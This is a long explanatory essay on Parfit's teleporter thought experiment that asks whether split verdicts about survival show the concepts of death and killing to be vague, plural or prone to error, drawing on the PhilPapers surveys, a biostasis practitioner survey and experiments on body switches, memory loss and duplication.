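# What divided judgments about teleportation show about the concepts of death and killing

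## The teleporter case and three ways to read a split verdict

Teletransportation is a thought experiment about personal identity, or what makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another. A machine destroys a person's body while recording its exact structure, and a second machine elsewhere builds a perfect duplicate out of new matter. People who understand the case disagree about whether the person who stepped into the first machine survives the trip or dies, and surveys of professional philosophers have found both answers well represented. The disagreement seems to extend to the words "death" and "killing", which everyone uses with confidence. If competent speakers cannot agree whether an event is a death, the concept of death may be vague, there may be several such concepts, or some of the speakers may be wrong. Which explanation is right matters in practice to anyone who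 hopes to teach an AI not to kill by showing it what humans count as killing.

### Parfit's story

The teleporter that philosophers discuss comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). To travel from Earth to Mars, the narrator enters a cubicle, presses a button and loses consciousness. A scanner destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell. It sends the recording by radio to Mars, where another machine builds a brain and body exactly like his from new matter. About an hour after the narrator pressed the button, someone wakes up on Mars who seems to remember pressing it and has the same cut on his upper lip that the narrator got shaving that morning. This is the destroy-and-rebuild case, or "the teleporter" for short.

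The details of the case rule out some easy answers. The duplicate is exact, so nobody can argue that the traveller dies because the machine loses a few memories or a trait of character. Nor can anyone argue that the traveller's own body made the trip in pieces, since the duplicate is made of new matter. Science fiction is often less definite about this. Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 12*, recalls that fans of *Star Trek* cannot agree whether the ship's transporter takes Captain Kirk's molecules apart and reassembles them or makes a physical copy of him. The difference affects whether we think the same thing has come back. Parfit mentions a gold watch that lies in pieces on a repairer's shelf for a month. Most owners would say that they got the same watch back, but not if the repairer had thrown the pieces away and handed over a new watch of the same model. Finally, because the scanner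 destroys the original, only one person is left with any claim to be the traveller.

Parfit reports two reactions. Some readers think that the man on Mars is the traveller and that the machine is merely a fast way to travel (the survival verdict). Others think that the traveller dies when he presses the button and that the man on Mars is someone else exactly like him (the death verdict). A trial run would not settle which verdict is right. The narrator is reassured by his wife, who has often made the trip and has nothing wrong with her, but a mere duplicate of her would feel just as well and be just as sure of who she was. The narrator's wording doesn't settle it either, since he expects from the start that "I" shall wake up on Mars. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit retells the story more neutrally, referring to "the person who wakes up on Mars".

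In the second half of the original story, the narrator presses the button and nothing seems to happen. An attendant explains that a new scanner records travellers without destroying them, but that it has damaged the narrator's heart and he will die within days. His duplicate on Mars is healthy. Over a video link, the duplicate promises to care for the narrator's wife and children and to finish his book, which consoles the narrator only a little. Parfit calls this the Branch-Line Case. It is hard to believe that the man on Mars is the narrator, because the two can hold a conversation, and when one pinches himself the other feels nothing. Yet the machine on Mars has done exactly what it did before. Anyone who thought of the teleporter as travel now has to explain why the traveller's arrival should depend on what happens to the body on Earth.

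### What would make him the same person

Everyone agrees that the man on Mars is exactly like the traveller, but people disagree over whether he *is* the traveller. Ordinary English blurs these two questions. Two white billiard balls may be exactly alike ("qualitatively identical"), but they are still two balls. If someone paints one of them red, it is no longer like its earlier self, but it is still the same ball ("numerically identical"). When people say that a man is "no longer the same person" since his accident, they mean that his character has changed, and they assume that he still exists. Whether the traveller survives depends on numerical identity, so an exact likeness doesn't settle it.

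An answer needs a criterion of personal identity, which in this debate means an account of what being the same person consists in, not a way of finding out whether someone is the same person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* gives the example of matching fingerprints, which are good evidence in court even though a person could survive without fingers.

According to the bodily criterion, a person lasts as long as the same living body or brain does. Parfit's version requires only that enough of the brain survives to be the brain of a living person, because people can survive the loss of much of the rest. The criterion allows for gradual replacement. A wooden ship can have every plank replaced over fifty years and remain the same ship, and most of the cells in a human body are replaced in a similar way. But the scanner destroys the whole brain at once, and the machine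 on Mars builds a new one from different matter, so on this criterion the traveller dies.

The psychological criterion ties a person's survival to someone's inheriting his memories, character and intentions in the right way. It descends from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who held, roughly, that a person is whoever he can remember being. That cannot be right as it stands, since people forget things they have done. To repair it, Parfit first counts all the direct psychological connections between a person on one day and on another. A memory is connected to the experience remembered, and an intention to the act that carries it out; a belief or desire that persists is also a connection. He calls connectedness strong when the number of connections over any day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly all actual people. Strong connectedness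 cannot itself be identity, because identity is transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C) and strong connectedness is not. A man of fifty is strongly connected to himself yesterday, and was strongly connected then to himself the day before, but he has far fewer connections with himself at thirty. So Parfit appeals to continuity, an overlapping chain of strong connections. An earlier and a later person are the same if such a chain links them, has the right kind of cause, and does not branch.

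The chain between the traveller and the man on Mars is complete, so whether the traveller survives depends on what kind of cause the psychological criterion requires. Memory and character normally depend on the continued existence of the brain, so the traveller dies on this criterion too if only the normal cause will do, but he lives if any reliable cause is enough. Adherents of the criterion disagree about this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Sydney Shoemaker among those who think that a person could move to another body if someone copied his brain state into it, and Peter Unger among those who deny it. When people set the psychological criterion against the bodily one, they usually have in mind the version that accepts any reliable cause.

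The clause about branching lets a defender of the generous version accept the ordinary teleporter as travel and still deny that the narrator of the Branch-Line Case is the man on Mars. But if copying a brain state preserves psychological continuity, then copying a healthy man creates a branch, and the clause implies that he ceases to exist even though nobody has touched him.

According to the further-fact view, survival is something beyond bodily and psychological continuity. The most familiar version is belief in a soul, though some philosophers think identity is an extra fact without positing an extra entity. The soul version gives no verdict on the teleporter without a theory of where souls go. If the traveller's soul goes to Mars, he survives. If it does not, he is gone and the man on Mars is somebody else. Asking the man on Mars would not help, because he would have the same apparent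 memories either way. Parfit reports that Locke and Immanuel Kant both saw that memories might even pass from one soul to another. Rejecting souls does not settle the case either, because someone who believes that the world is wholly physical can consistently accept the psychological criterion.

### From dying to killing

These criteria concern whether the traveller continues to exist, and it takes a further step to conclude that a traveller who doesn't has died. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002, revised July 2026), a living thing dies when it loses the capacity to sustain itself through its own vital activities. Something that no longer exists has no capacities, so a person who stops existing has died.

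A well-known exception comes from the philosopher Jay Rosenberg. In a 1983 passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Disappearing Act* (2013), he imagines a healthy amoeba called Alvin, who divides in two at midnight. The next day Alvin is nowhere in his drop of pond water, so his life must have ended, yet he clearly did not die. It would be a stretch to describe the teleporter this way, because Alvin's living matter carries on in his offspring, while the scanner leaves none of the traveler's living matter on Earth.

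The possibility that someone might die and come back is a harder complication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a device that chops a person into cells or atoms, stores them and later reassembles them exactly as they were. If the same person exists at the end, he was not alive while his atoms were in storage, and the device has brought him back from the dead. Parfit's traveller also has no body for a time, so one could hold that he dies on Earth *and* lives again on Mars. The two camps, however, disagree about whether he dies for good and someone else takes his place.

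On the common-sense account, to kill someone is to cause his death. Nobody doubts that operating the teleporter's scanner destroys the traveller's body, so the causal part of the account is met whatever one thinks about identity, and whether anyone killed him depends on whether he died. If nothing settles whether he died, nothing settles whether the operator killed him either.

The common-sense account may be too simple. *On killing as causing death* (2016) argues that a definition of death and a theory of causation do not fully capture the meaning of "killing", because the notion also presumes some default, which often involves ethical considerations. In Parfit's story the traveller presses the button himself, but in another version a technician might press it, or a company might sell the trip without mentioning that many people regard it as fatal. Two people who agreed that the traveller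 dies could still disagree about who killed him, or whether "killed" is the right word. This doubt about killing is in addition to the doubt about whether he dies.

Whether a killing is wrong is a further question. Most people accept killing in self-defence, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. The teleporter case also seems to lack much of what makes an ordinary killing terrible, because someone with the traveller's intentions goes on to finish his book and love his children. Parfit held that destruction followed by replication is about as good as ordinary survival. A person who agrees with Parfit could consistently judge that the traveller dies, that the operator kills him, and that this is hardly wrong. Someone who thinks the traveller survives could still think it seriously wrong to push an unwilling man into the cubicle. Judging that it is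 permissible to use the teleporter is therefore poor evidence of believing that the traveller survives.

### Three readings of the split

Suppose that a hundred people hear the story, understand it, and divide about evenly between the survival verdict and the death verdict.

On the vague reading, people's judgments divide because nothing settles whether "death" applies. The standard parallel is "bald". Some men are clearly bald, others clearly are not, and for some in between, a speaker could know the position of every hair and still not know whether to call them bald. If speakers had to answer yes or no, their answers would vary. Parfit gives another parallel, in which a club stops meeting and years later some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. If neither the old rules nor any law settles whether it is the same club, Parfit thinks that the question has no answer, and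 that anyone who knows who met when already knows everything there is to know. The club is the closer parallel because the teleporter case combines complete psychological continuity with no bodily continuity, whereas a thinning head of hair lies partway along a single scale. The two kinds of continuity nearly always go together in ordinary life, so speakers may never have had to choose between them when using the word "death".

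On the plural reading, both sides can be right. One camp might mean by "death" the end of a living organism and the other the end of a mental life, just as two colleagues can disagree about whether a meeting held every other Monday is "biweekly" because one uses the word for "every two weeks" and the other for "twice a week". On another version, everyone has the same concept, but its correct application varies with the attitudes of the person concerned, as a curry can be too hot for one diner and not for another. Not every ambiguity would explain the split. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on death distinguishes the state of being dead, the process of dying and certain events within that process, but the two camps disagree about the traveller in all of these senses. An ambiguity in "same person" is a likelier explanation, since a respondent who takes it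 to mean "exactly alike" will say yes without disagreeing with one who takes it to mean "one and the same" and says no.

On the error reading, the question has a correct answer and some people get it wrong. It is like two friends adding up a restaurant bill and getting different totals. They mean the same thing by "total", the total is not a matter of taste, and at least one of them has made a mistake. In the teleporter case, the mistake might be a false belief about souls, a misunderstanding of the story, or a verdict that conflicts with the same person's verdict on another case. The error reading does not by itself support either verdict.

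These readings can overlap. If the vague reading is right, people who are certain that the traveller dies and people who are certain that he lives are both mistaken, but not in the way their opponents claim.

An even split among the hundred fits all three readings, because borderline cases, double meanings and bad arithmetic can each divide people evenly. Unanimity would not settle much either, since all hundred might lean the same way on a borderline case or share an error. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit makes a related point about the whole method, that imaginary cases reveal "not what the truth is, but what we believe". Telling the readings apart requires looking at how people hold their verdicts and what makes those verdicts change.

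| Reading | Everyday parallel | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | Is a man with thinning hair bald? | Individuals hesitate, or answer differently on different days |
| Plural | Is a meeting every other Monday "biweekly"? | Stable camps whose members talk past each other |
| Error | What does the bill come to? | Verdicts shift when someone exposes a false belief or an inconsistency |

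None of these signs is decisive. People hesitate over long sums as well as over whether someone with a receding hairline is bald, so hesitation may only reflect difficulty. Confidence does not rule out vagueness either. Parfit (1987) observes that most people who imagine themselves in such cases are "not merely baffled" and have definite convictions, which seems to count against the vague reading. But he also thinks that people naturally assume their own survival must be all or nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* records the same intuition, that nobody can be a bit dead and a bit alive. Someone who assumes this will pick a side in a borderline case and feel sure of it.

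Stable camps also have more than one possible explanation. A mistaken view about the teleporter could last a lifetime, particularly where upbringing or religion supports it, because no experience ever corrects it, unlike a mistake in adding up a restaurant bill. And a person who has two concepts of death and alternates between them will appear to waver.

Shifts are perhaps the best evidence of the three, but they need careful interpretation. A woman might give the survival verdict on the ordinary teleporter but deny that the narrator of the Branch-Line Case is the man on Mars. If a friend points out that the machine on Mars does the same thing in both cases, she might give up the survival verdict, or she might keep it and add a clause against branching. Either revision makes her consistent, so her change of mind does not show that she moved towards the truth. Shifts would be stronger evidence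 if people who began in both camps moved in the same direction after learning the same fact.

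## The PhilPapers surveys of 2009 and 2020

Professional philosophers divide over the teleporter in much the same way as the hundred imaginary people. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, asked large numbers of them about the case in 2009 and 2020. Each time, about a third gave the survival verdict, roughly as many gave the death verdict, and many others declined to choose. Because respondents could say that the question has no answer, the results bear on the vague reading in a way that a forced choice would not.

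### The question and who answered it

The first survey took place in November 2009 and covered 931 philosophers from 99 departments in Australia, Canada, continental Europe, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It asked them 30 very short philosophical questions, and *What do philosophers believe?* presents the results. According to PhilPapers' *The Survey questions*, the full teleporter question was "Teletransporter (new matter): survival or death?" Respondents could "accept" either answer or "lean toward" it, and the headline figures combine the two groups.

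Carroll (2009), in *Who Are You?*, remarked that the question came with no further description, so respondents had to supply the story themselves. The words "new matter" rule out a machine that reassembles the traveller's own molecules, but a choice between two words leaves some doubt about what respondents meant. A philosopher who agrees with Parfit that being replicated is about as good as surviving might choose "survival" even if she believes that the traveller strictly ceases to exist. Another might choose "death" because the traveller dies on Earth, while believing that he lives again on Mars. In their reflections on the survey's design for PhilPapers, its editors report that the brevity of the answer options was a common complaint.

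In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers describe the second survey as a follow-up with 100 questions and a broader population. It ran from mid-October to mid-November 2020. The organisers invited 7,685 people, including the regular faculty of all but the smallest philosophy departments in six English-speaking countries and philosophers elsewhere who publish in English, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. The teleporter question had the same wording as in 2009, and PhilPapers' *Survey questions* lists it among those for all participants. In total, 210 people skipped it or said they were not familiar enough with the issue.

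### A reversal that mostly disappears

PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results* reports that in 2009, 337 of the 931 philosophers (36.2%) accepted or leaned toward survival and 290 (31.1%) death, while 304 (32.7%) gave some other response. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives the 2020 figures as 35.2% for survival, 40.1% for death and 24.8% for other responses. It isn't safe to conclude from these figures that a five-point lead for survival turned into a five-point lead for death, or that fewer philosophers were undecided.

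The apparent fall in "other" comes from a change in how responses were counted. In 2009 the organisers counted people who skipped the question or were unfamiliar with the issue as "other". The 2020 headline figures exclude such people. If we add back the 210 excluded, "other" rises to about 33.6%, slightly more than in 2009. The 2009 figures also count people who endorsed both verdicts as "other", while the 2020 figures count them once for each verdict. So few people endorsed both that this changes each verdict's share by less than half a percentage point.

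The change in the population surveyed affects the two verdicts more. For a fairer comparison, PhilPapers compares the 99 departments from 2009 with 100 similar departments from 2020, chosen largely by their rankings, and counts only respondents who endorsed a single answer. In those 100 departments, 648 people completed the 2020 survey.

| Group | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, 99 departments, including skips | 36.2% | 31.1% | 32.7% |
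| 2020 headline, excluding skips | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| 2020, all 1,785 respondents, including skips | 31.1% | 35.4% | 33.6% |
| 2020, 100 comparable departments, including skips | 36.0% | 34.3% | 29.7% |

Among philosophers in the kind of department surveyed in 2009, survival was still slightly ahead in 2020. Its lead had shrunk from about five points to less than two, a change that could easily arise by chance in samples of this size. Most of the apparent reversal comes from philosophers the first survey did not try to reach. They differ from their colleagues in several ways (for example, more believe in God and fewer work in the analytic tradition), any of which might affect their views on teleporters.

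Those who chose to reply may also be unusual. The share of specialists in metaphysics and epistemology was about one and a half times as large among the 2020 respondents as among the people invited, and women were underrepresented. These two biases make little difference, since adjusting for specialism and gender lowers the share of all respondents who chose survival from 31.1% to 30.1% and the share who chose death from 35.4% to 33.7%. The adjustment cannot correct for characteristics that the organisers had no record of, such as a willingness to take sides. Philosophers' answers also may not represent the views of people who have never heard of Parfit, whom experimenters have questioned using more detailed stories.

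### What "other" includes

In 2009, respondents who did not want to pick a verdict had ten other options. They could accept both verdicts, reject both, accept an intermediate view, or accept another alternative. They could also call the question too unclear to answer, deny that there is a fact of the matter, or say that they were undecided or did not know the issue well enough. The last two options were to choose "other" or skip the question. The 2020 survey kept most of these responses but let people evaluate each verdict separately.

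"There is no fact of the matter" is essentially the vague reading, although someone could choose it for other reasons. "Too unclear to answer" is harder to interpret, because a philosopher who chooses it might mean that the concept of death is unclear, or only that the six-word question is. "Agnostic/undecided" seems to fit the error reading better, since undecided people usually suppose there is something to find out.

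Some of the philosophers who were undecided about the teleporter may think that "death" is vague. On the epistemic theory of vagueness, which 24.2% of philosophers in the 2020 survey accepted or leaned toward, a word like "bald" has a sharp boundary that nobody can discover. A man with thinning hair is either bald or not, and we cannot know which. Someone who holds this theory and thinks that the teleporter is a borderline case of death would say that she doesn't know whether the traveller dies, rather than that there is no fact of the matter.

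PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives only a total for "other", but that total shows that at most a quarter of those who answered denied that there is a fact of the matter. The real proportion is presumably much lower. The results for two moral dilemmas give some idea of how such responses divide. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. According to PhilPapers' *Trolley problem*, 6.2% of respondents said that there is no fact of the matter about what one ought to do, 5.1% that the question is too unclear, and 7.7% that they were undecided. In the footbridge case, where the only way to save the five is to push a man into the trolley's path, PhilPapers' *Footbridge* gives 4.9%, 4.4% and 8.6% for the same answers. Denying that there is a fact of the matter might well be more popular for the teleporter, since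 Parfit made that view famous there, but the results for the dilemmas are a reason not to treat the whole of "other" as support for the vague reading.

About three quarters of the philosophers who answered in 2020 took a side, though they could have answered that there was no fact of the matter. This is good evidence that most of them do not accept the vague reading, but weaker evidence that the reading is false. If Parfit is right that people naturally assume their own survival must be all or nothing, philosophers may assume it too. The headline figures also combine those who accept a verdict with those who only lean toward it, so we cannot tell from them how many felt sure.

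The plural reading gets even less explicit support, with fewer than one in a hundred of those who answered endorsing both verdicts. This probably understates the number of pluralists, because some may have written in a view instead of ticking both boxes. When asked whether classical or non-classical logic is correct, 76 people endorsed both answers and another 35 wrote in "pluralism" or something like it. More importantly, the plural reading doesn't require anyone to be a pluralist. If the two camps use "death" in different senses without noticing, each person will tick a single answer and think the other camp is wrong.

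### Whether the answers fit together

The error reading would gain support if many philosophers' verdicts conflicted with their own theories. At first glance, the 2020 results suggest that they do. On personal identity, 43.7% favoured the "psychological view", 19.1% the "biological view" and 14.9% the further-fact view. The first two labels correspond roughly to the psychological and bodily criteria. The psychological view had 705 supporters, but only 555 respondents gave the survival verdict that one might expect to go with it. At least 150 supporters of the psychological view therefore did not say that the traveller survives.

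They need not have contradicted themselves, since anyone who thinks that psychological continuity requires the same brain should say that the traveller dies. Others among the 150 may have been undecided about the teleporter or skipped the question. Similarly, 631 people gave the death verdict, but the biological and further-fact views had at most 548 supporters between them, so at least 83 of the 631 held neither view. Some of them may well hold the psychological view and think that the brain has to survive.

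The size of the first gap also depends on who is answering. In 2009 the gap was reversed, with 33.6% for the psychological view and 36.2% for survival. In the comparable departments in 2020, the two figures were almost equal, at 37.0% and 36.0%. But equal totals wouldn't show that philosophers are consistent, because the third who hold the psychological view and the third who give the survival verdict could be the same people or two groups with no members in common.

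The organisers compared each philosopher's answer about the teleporter with their answer about mind uploading, which the survey described as "brain replaced by digital emulation". Among the 806 philosophers in this comparison, the correlation between the two survival verdicts was 0.65, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This was among the half-dozen strongest correlations between any two answers in the survey, which would be surprising if philosophers were answering more or less at random. Whatever leads them to say that the traveller survives seems to apply to more than one story.

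The totals for uploading are nevertheless very different. Only 27.5% of respondents said the person survives and 54.2% said he dies, a ratio of about one to two. Most had volunteered to answer extra questions, but the ratio was about the same among those randomly assigned the question. Evidently a fair number of philosophers who would not call the teleporter fatal are unwilling to say a person can survive as software.

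Someone could reasonably think that people survive the teleporter but not uploading. The teleporter builds another living brain, and there is no special reason to think that brain would be unconscious, whereas a digital emulation might have no experiences. Philosophers who thought that AI systems could be conscious were more likely to say that people survive uploading (the correlation was 0.36), as one would expect if doubts about digital consciousness influence their answers. The opposite combination, surviving uploading but not the teleporter, looks harder to defend. But it could be consistent if the respondent imagined the emulation gradually replacing the brain, because the survey didn't specify how fast the replacement happens.

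The organisers also tested whether philosophers answered the teleporter question differently after answering the one about personal identity. If people's verdicts and theories often clashed, being reminded of their theory might lead some to change their verdict. The organisers found no statistically significant effect, although they found a strong order effect between the trolley and footbridge cases. The test could have missed a small effect, and philosophers who work on personal identity may already have their theory in mind without a reminder.

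### Biostasis practitioners

Whether someone can survive as an emulation is a practical question for people who work in biostasis, the field that preserves people after legal death in the hope that future technology will revive them. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, sent a questionnaire to 46 practitioners and received 22 replies. The respondents thought the first method of revival would probably be whole brain emulation, in which a computer runs a detailed model of the preserved brain. But they disagreed about whether this would genuinely revive the person.

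They agreed much more about what a preserved brain contains. Seventeen of the 21 who chose a standard answer thought that long-term memories consist mainly in which neurons are connected and how strongly. Seventeen also said they would be convinced that the information critical to personal identity had most likely survived if samples of a preserved brain showed that the connections could still be traced. So people can largely agree that the information is there and still disagree about whether a computer running it would be the patient. This counts against one simple version of the error reading, which holds that the two sides disagree because of ignorance about how memory works.

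Twenty-two people are too few to support much more than that, since each accounts for nearly five percentage points. The sample was also far from random, because McKenzie and colleagues recruited through their collaborators' networks and among the speakers at a biostasis conference, and let respondents forward the questionnaire. They warn that practitioners are probably more optimistic about the field than scientists in general, but it is hard to say which way this would bias opinion about emulation. Half of the 20 who described their focus worked mainly on preserving measurable structure, and they have an obvious reason to hope that a copy of the structure would count as the patient. Six worked mainly on reversible preservation, which would bring back the original brain or body, so they have less at stake in whether a copy counts.

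### The same philosophers eleven years later

Among philosophers who took part in both PhilPapers surveys, the share choosing survival fell from 39.5% in 2009 to 35.9% in 2020, while the share choosing death rose from 32.9% to 33.8%. Other responses rose from 27.6% to 30.3%. The lead for survival shrank from 6.6 points to 2.1. The largest change in this group on any of the 30 shared questions was on the trolley problem, where the lead for diverting the trolley shrank from 68.6 points to 56.7.

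These are net changes, so they don't establish that the two camps are stable. If forty philosophers had moved from survival to death and forty others from death to survival, the totals would have stayed the same. A large group of people who decided by tossing a coin would also produce steady totals. Steady totals therefore don't undermine the vague reading, even if people facing a borderline case should waver. The strong link between the teleporter and uploading verdicts makes it unlikely that philosophers are doing anything like tossing a coin, but that link comes from a single survey and doesn't show how many would give the same answer eleven years later.

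Even if most of these philosophers would give the same answer about teleportation again, that wouldn't tell us whether the question has an answer, because philosophers seem to be just as consistent on questions that almost everyone thinks do have one. In the same group, the share of atheists went from 78.6% to 77.2% and the share of theists from 10.1% to 10.7%, and hardly anyone would infer that the existence of God is a borderline matter or that both sides are right. Philosophers who have taught and defended a view for years also have reasons to keep it that have little to do with its truth.

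The lack of movement is a slight problem for anyone who hopes that argument will expose a mistake on one side. Eleven years is a short time in philosophy, and a slow convergence on the death verdict might look much like this at first. But death gained only 0.9 of the 3.6 percentage points that survival lost among these philosophers. The other 2.7 points went to respondents who would not or could not choose.

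## Experiments on body switches and memory loss

The philosophers' totals cannot show whether any one person's verdicts contradict each other. If individuals often contradicted themselves, that would favour the error reading, or suggest that the ordinary idea of survival is incoherent. In 1970 the philosopher Bernard Williams published two stories that seem to lead the same reader to opposite verdicts, and experimenters have since tested versions of them on people with no training in philosophy.

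### Williams's two stories

In the first story, two men exchange minds, so that each man's memories and character end up in the other's body. It is natural to think that each man has gone where his mind went. In the second story, someone tells you that you will be in great pain, but that he will first erase your memories and character. Most readers still expect to feel the pain, which suggests that a person stays with his body. Yet the second story describes what happens to one of the bodies in the first. Anyone who trusts both reactions has to say that a man leaves with his mind and also stays behind with his body.

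Williams thought the second reaction was stronger and sided with the bodily criterion. Others have suspected that neither reaction is reliable, because both are products of framing and depend on how someone tells the story rather than on what happens in it. In a well-known example, people prefer an operation with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. Williams told his first story about other people and his second about "you", and he suspected that this was why the reactions differed.

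Latham and colleagues' *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* reviews the early experiments. Blok, Newman and Rips (2005) used a version of the first story in which surgeons move a patient's brain into a new body. Participants judged that the patient survived if his memories were preserved, but not if they were lost. Nichols and Bruno (2010) found the same pattern on a scale from 0 to 9, with an average answer of 5.95 when the memories were intact and 4.09 when they were not. Neither average is far from 4.5, the undecided midpoint. An average of 4.09 could come from a group that leans slightly towards death, an even split, or a majority who weakly favour survival and a minority who firmly reject it.

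Nichols and Bruno also tested a story about pain, in which doctors have to erase the memories and character from your brain to stop an infection, and will then give you a series of painful injections. Participants tended to say that they would feel the pain. The contrast between the two stories remained when both were about "you" or both were about someone else, so Williams's explanation of it seems to be wrong.

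These results resemble the contradiction that Williams described, but in neither story do the patient's mind and body both survive separately. In the transplant story the old body is destroyed, and in the pain story no one's mind is moved to another body. Someone who thinks that either the same mind or the same body is enough for survival can consistently say that the patient lives on in a new body with his memories, does not live on in a new body without them, and would still feel pain in his old body after losing them. That view leads to a contradiction only if the mind and the body are separated and both survive.

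### Survival in every condition

Latham and colleagues tested Williams's predictions more fully. Their first experiment had 733 participants after exclusions, recruited in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each read one of eight stories, which varied in whether the procedure was a brain transplant or a brain wipe, whether it succeeded, and whether painful injections followed. A successful transplant preserved the patient's memories and character. A wipe erased them whether it succeeded or failed, and a failed wipe also ended the patient's bodily continuity. Participants whose story had no injections answered yes or no to the question "Do you survive the procedure?" The others answered yes or no to whether they would feel the pain, which the researchers treated as a judgment about survival.

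A majority answered yes in all eight conditions. Significantly fewer people said yes when the procedure failed than when it succeeded if there were no injections, but failure made no detectable difference if there were.

Each participant read only one story, so the experiment could not show that any individual gave contradictory answers. It could still have shown that many people were disposed to contradict themselves. If 80% of one group had given one verdict and 80% of another had given an incompatible one, at least 60% of people would presumably have given both if asked. But the majorities in all the groups agreed.

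The second experiment, with 1,109 people after exclusions, tested two possible explanations for these judgments of survival. Participants might have assumed that some stream of consciousness continued even after the memories had gone, so some of the new stories specified that no such stream connected the patient before the procedure with anyone afterwards. Participants might also have been deferring to the doctors, who were unlikely to offer a fatal operation as a patient's only chance of survival, so other stories replaced the doctors with scientists who had no interest in whether the patient survived. Neither change had a detectable effect, and most people still said that the patient survived.

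A third set of stories gave the patient who woke up a separate name, to make it easier to imagine that this was a new person. Most participants again said yes when asked whether the named patient would wake up or feel the pain. The researchers count these answers as judgments that the participant would survive, but someone who thought the named patient was a new person should also say yes. Asking participants directly whether they *were* the named patient is a better test, and only 62.5% of 392 people said they were; the rest denied it.

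Latham and colleagues conclude that people require very little to judge that someone has survived. Perhaps people believe in a featureless soul that can outlast both mind and body, or perhaps they think survival comes in degrees and answer yes when there is enough of it. The researchers also suggest, in a form of the plural reading, that people have three concepts: a minimal one of simply surviving, one tied to the mind that matters for responsibility, and one tied to the body that helps us keep track of people in daily life. People would then say yes more readily when more of these concepts apply.

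Much of the pattern has a less exotic explanation. In the transplant stories, the patient's brain ends up in the new body even when the memories do not. Parfit's version of the bodily criterion requires only that enough of the brain survives, so someone who accepts this criterion should say yes whether or not the transplant succeeds, and also when the brain is wiped but the body lasts. Only the judgments about failed brain wipes are hard to explain this way. The teleporter destroys the brain, so we can infer little from these majorities about how the same people would judge it.

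The experiments also excluded just over half of their participants, 784 of 1,517 in the first and 1,202 of 2,311 in the second. Most had failed a question that checked their attention and understanding. The researchers reply that 33% and 44% of the philosophy students whom Nichols and Bruno tested had misunderstood the pain stories, and that excluding those students did not change the pattern of results. This is somewhat reassuring, but one of the check questions in the first experiment asked what the doctors *expected* the procedure to do, so a participant could pass it without noticing that the procedure had gone wrong. Such participants would inflate the survival verdicts in the failure conditions.

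The question about pain is a bigger problem. "Will you feel the pain?" presupposes that someone after the operation will be "you", much as Parfit's narrator assumes that "I" shall wake up on Mars. A participant might also say no because he thinks a wiped brain cannot feel anything. The first experiment always asked about pain when there were injections and about survival when there were none, so we cannot tell whether the injections or the wording cancelled the effect of failure. Even "Do you survive the procedure?" is ambiguous, because in a hospital story it usually means "Does the patient leave the operating theatre alive?"

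### Still Jim, or still the same man

The early experiments may appear to conflict because they measured different things. *The moral self and moral duties* (Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu, 2020) describes Nichols and Bruno's transplant experiment as being about whether the patient was "still Jim". If participants took this loosely, as when people say an accident has left a man "no longer the same person", the lower rating after memory loss reflects how much Jim has changed. The same participants could then expect to feel pain after losing their own memories without contradicting themselves.

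Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues tested this explanation with a related story in *One—But Not the Same*. In the story, surgeons replace damaged parts of Jim's brain with stored tissue. Afterwards the patient either thinks and acts as before, has no memories, or has no moral conscience. The 171 participants in the final sample rated the statement "He is still Jim" on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). The average was 1.93 for the unchanged patient, 2.73 for the one without memories and 3.22 for the one without a conscience.

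Participants also had to say how many people, apart from the doctors, the story described. An answer of two would imply that the operation had replaced Jim with somebody else. Most answered one: 91% of those who read about the patient without memories, 93% of those who read about the patient without a conscience, and 86% of those who read about the unchanged patient. All three groups agreed almost equally strongly that the patient was born in Chicago. So losing his memories made Jim less "Jim" in some sense, but few participants thought it had made him a second person.

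Lithuanian has separate phrases for "the very same" (*tas pats*) and "just the same in kind" (*toks pats*). Everett and colleagues report that when Berniūnas and Dranseika (2016) made this difference explicit to Lithuanian speakers, more of them agreed that someone who had lost his memories was the same person. This supports a modest form of the plural reading, since some people who seem to disagree about survival are answering different questions. But the ambiguity may not explain the whole split over the teleporter, because Jim keeps his body and most of his brain, which gives participants an obvious reason to count one person, while the traveller keeps neither.

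### One man on two planets

Giving a person two successors can test whether people think that either the mind or the body is enough for a person to survive, or that an exact copy is. In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, Weaver and Turri (2018) told participants about Derek, who enters a "Quantum Teletransporter" at home on Earth to visit both his wife on Venus and his mother on Mars. The machine scans him and sends the information to both planets. A figure steps out on each planet and gets a hug, and the house on Earth is empty. Of the 50 people who read this story, 70% said that Derek hugged both his wife and his mother. They could instead have said that someone else hugged one or both of the women.

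The researchers then removed features that might have encouraged this answer. In one version, surgeons put half of Derek's brain into each of two new bodies, and 73% gave the same response. In others, Derek goes to fetch a shirt from Venus and trousers from Mars, so no affectionate relative greets him. When the two figures stayed on their planets for up to a week, 80% said that Derek retrieved both garments. About as many said so when one figure gained five pounds and the other lost five.

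If Derek is both the man on Venus and the man on Mars, the transitivity of identity implies that the man on Venus is the man on Mars. Many of the participants apparently accepted that conclusion. In the experiment that lasted up to a week, 82% agreed at least somewhat that the same person retrieved the shirt and the trousers. These people have given up the rule that a person cannot be in two places at once. That is strange, and to most philosophers it looks like a blunder in logic, but it breaks no law of identity. The garment stories make it less strange by ending with a single man on Earth holding both garments.

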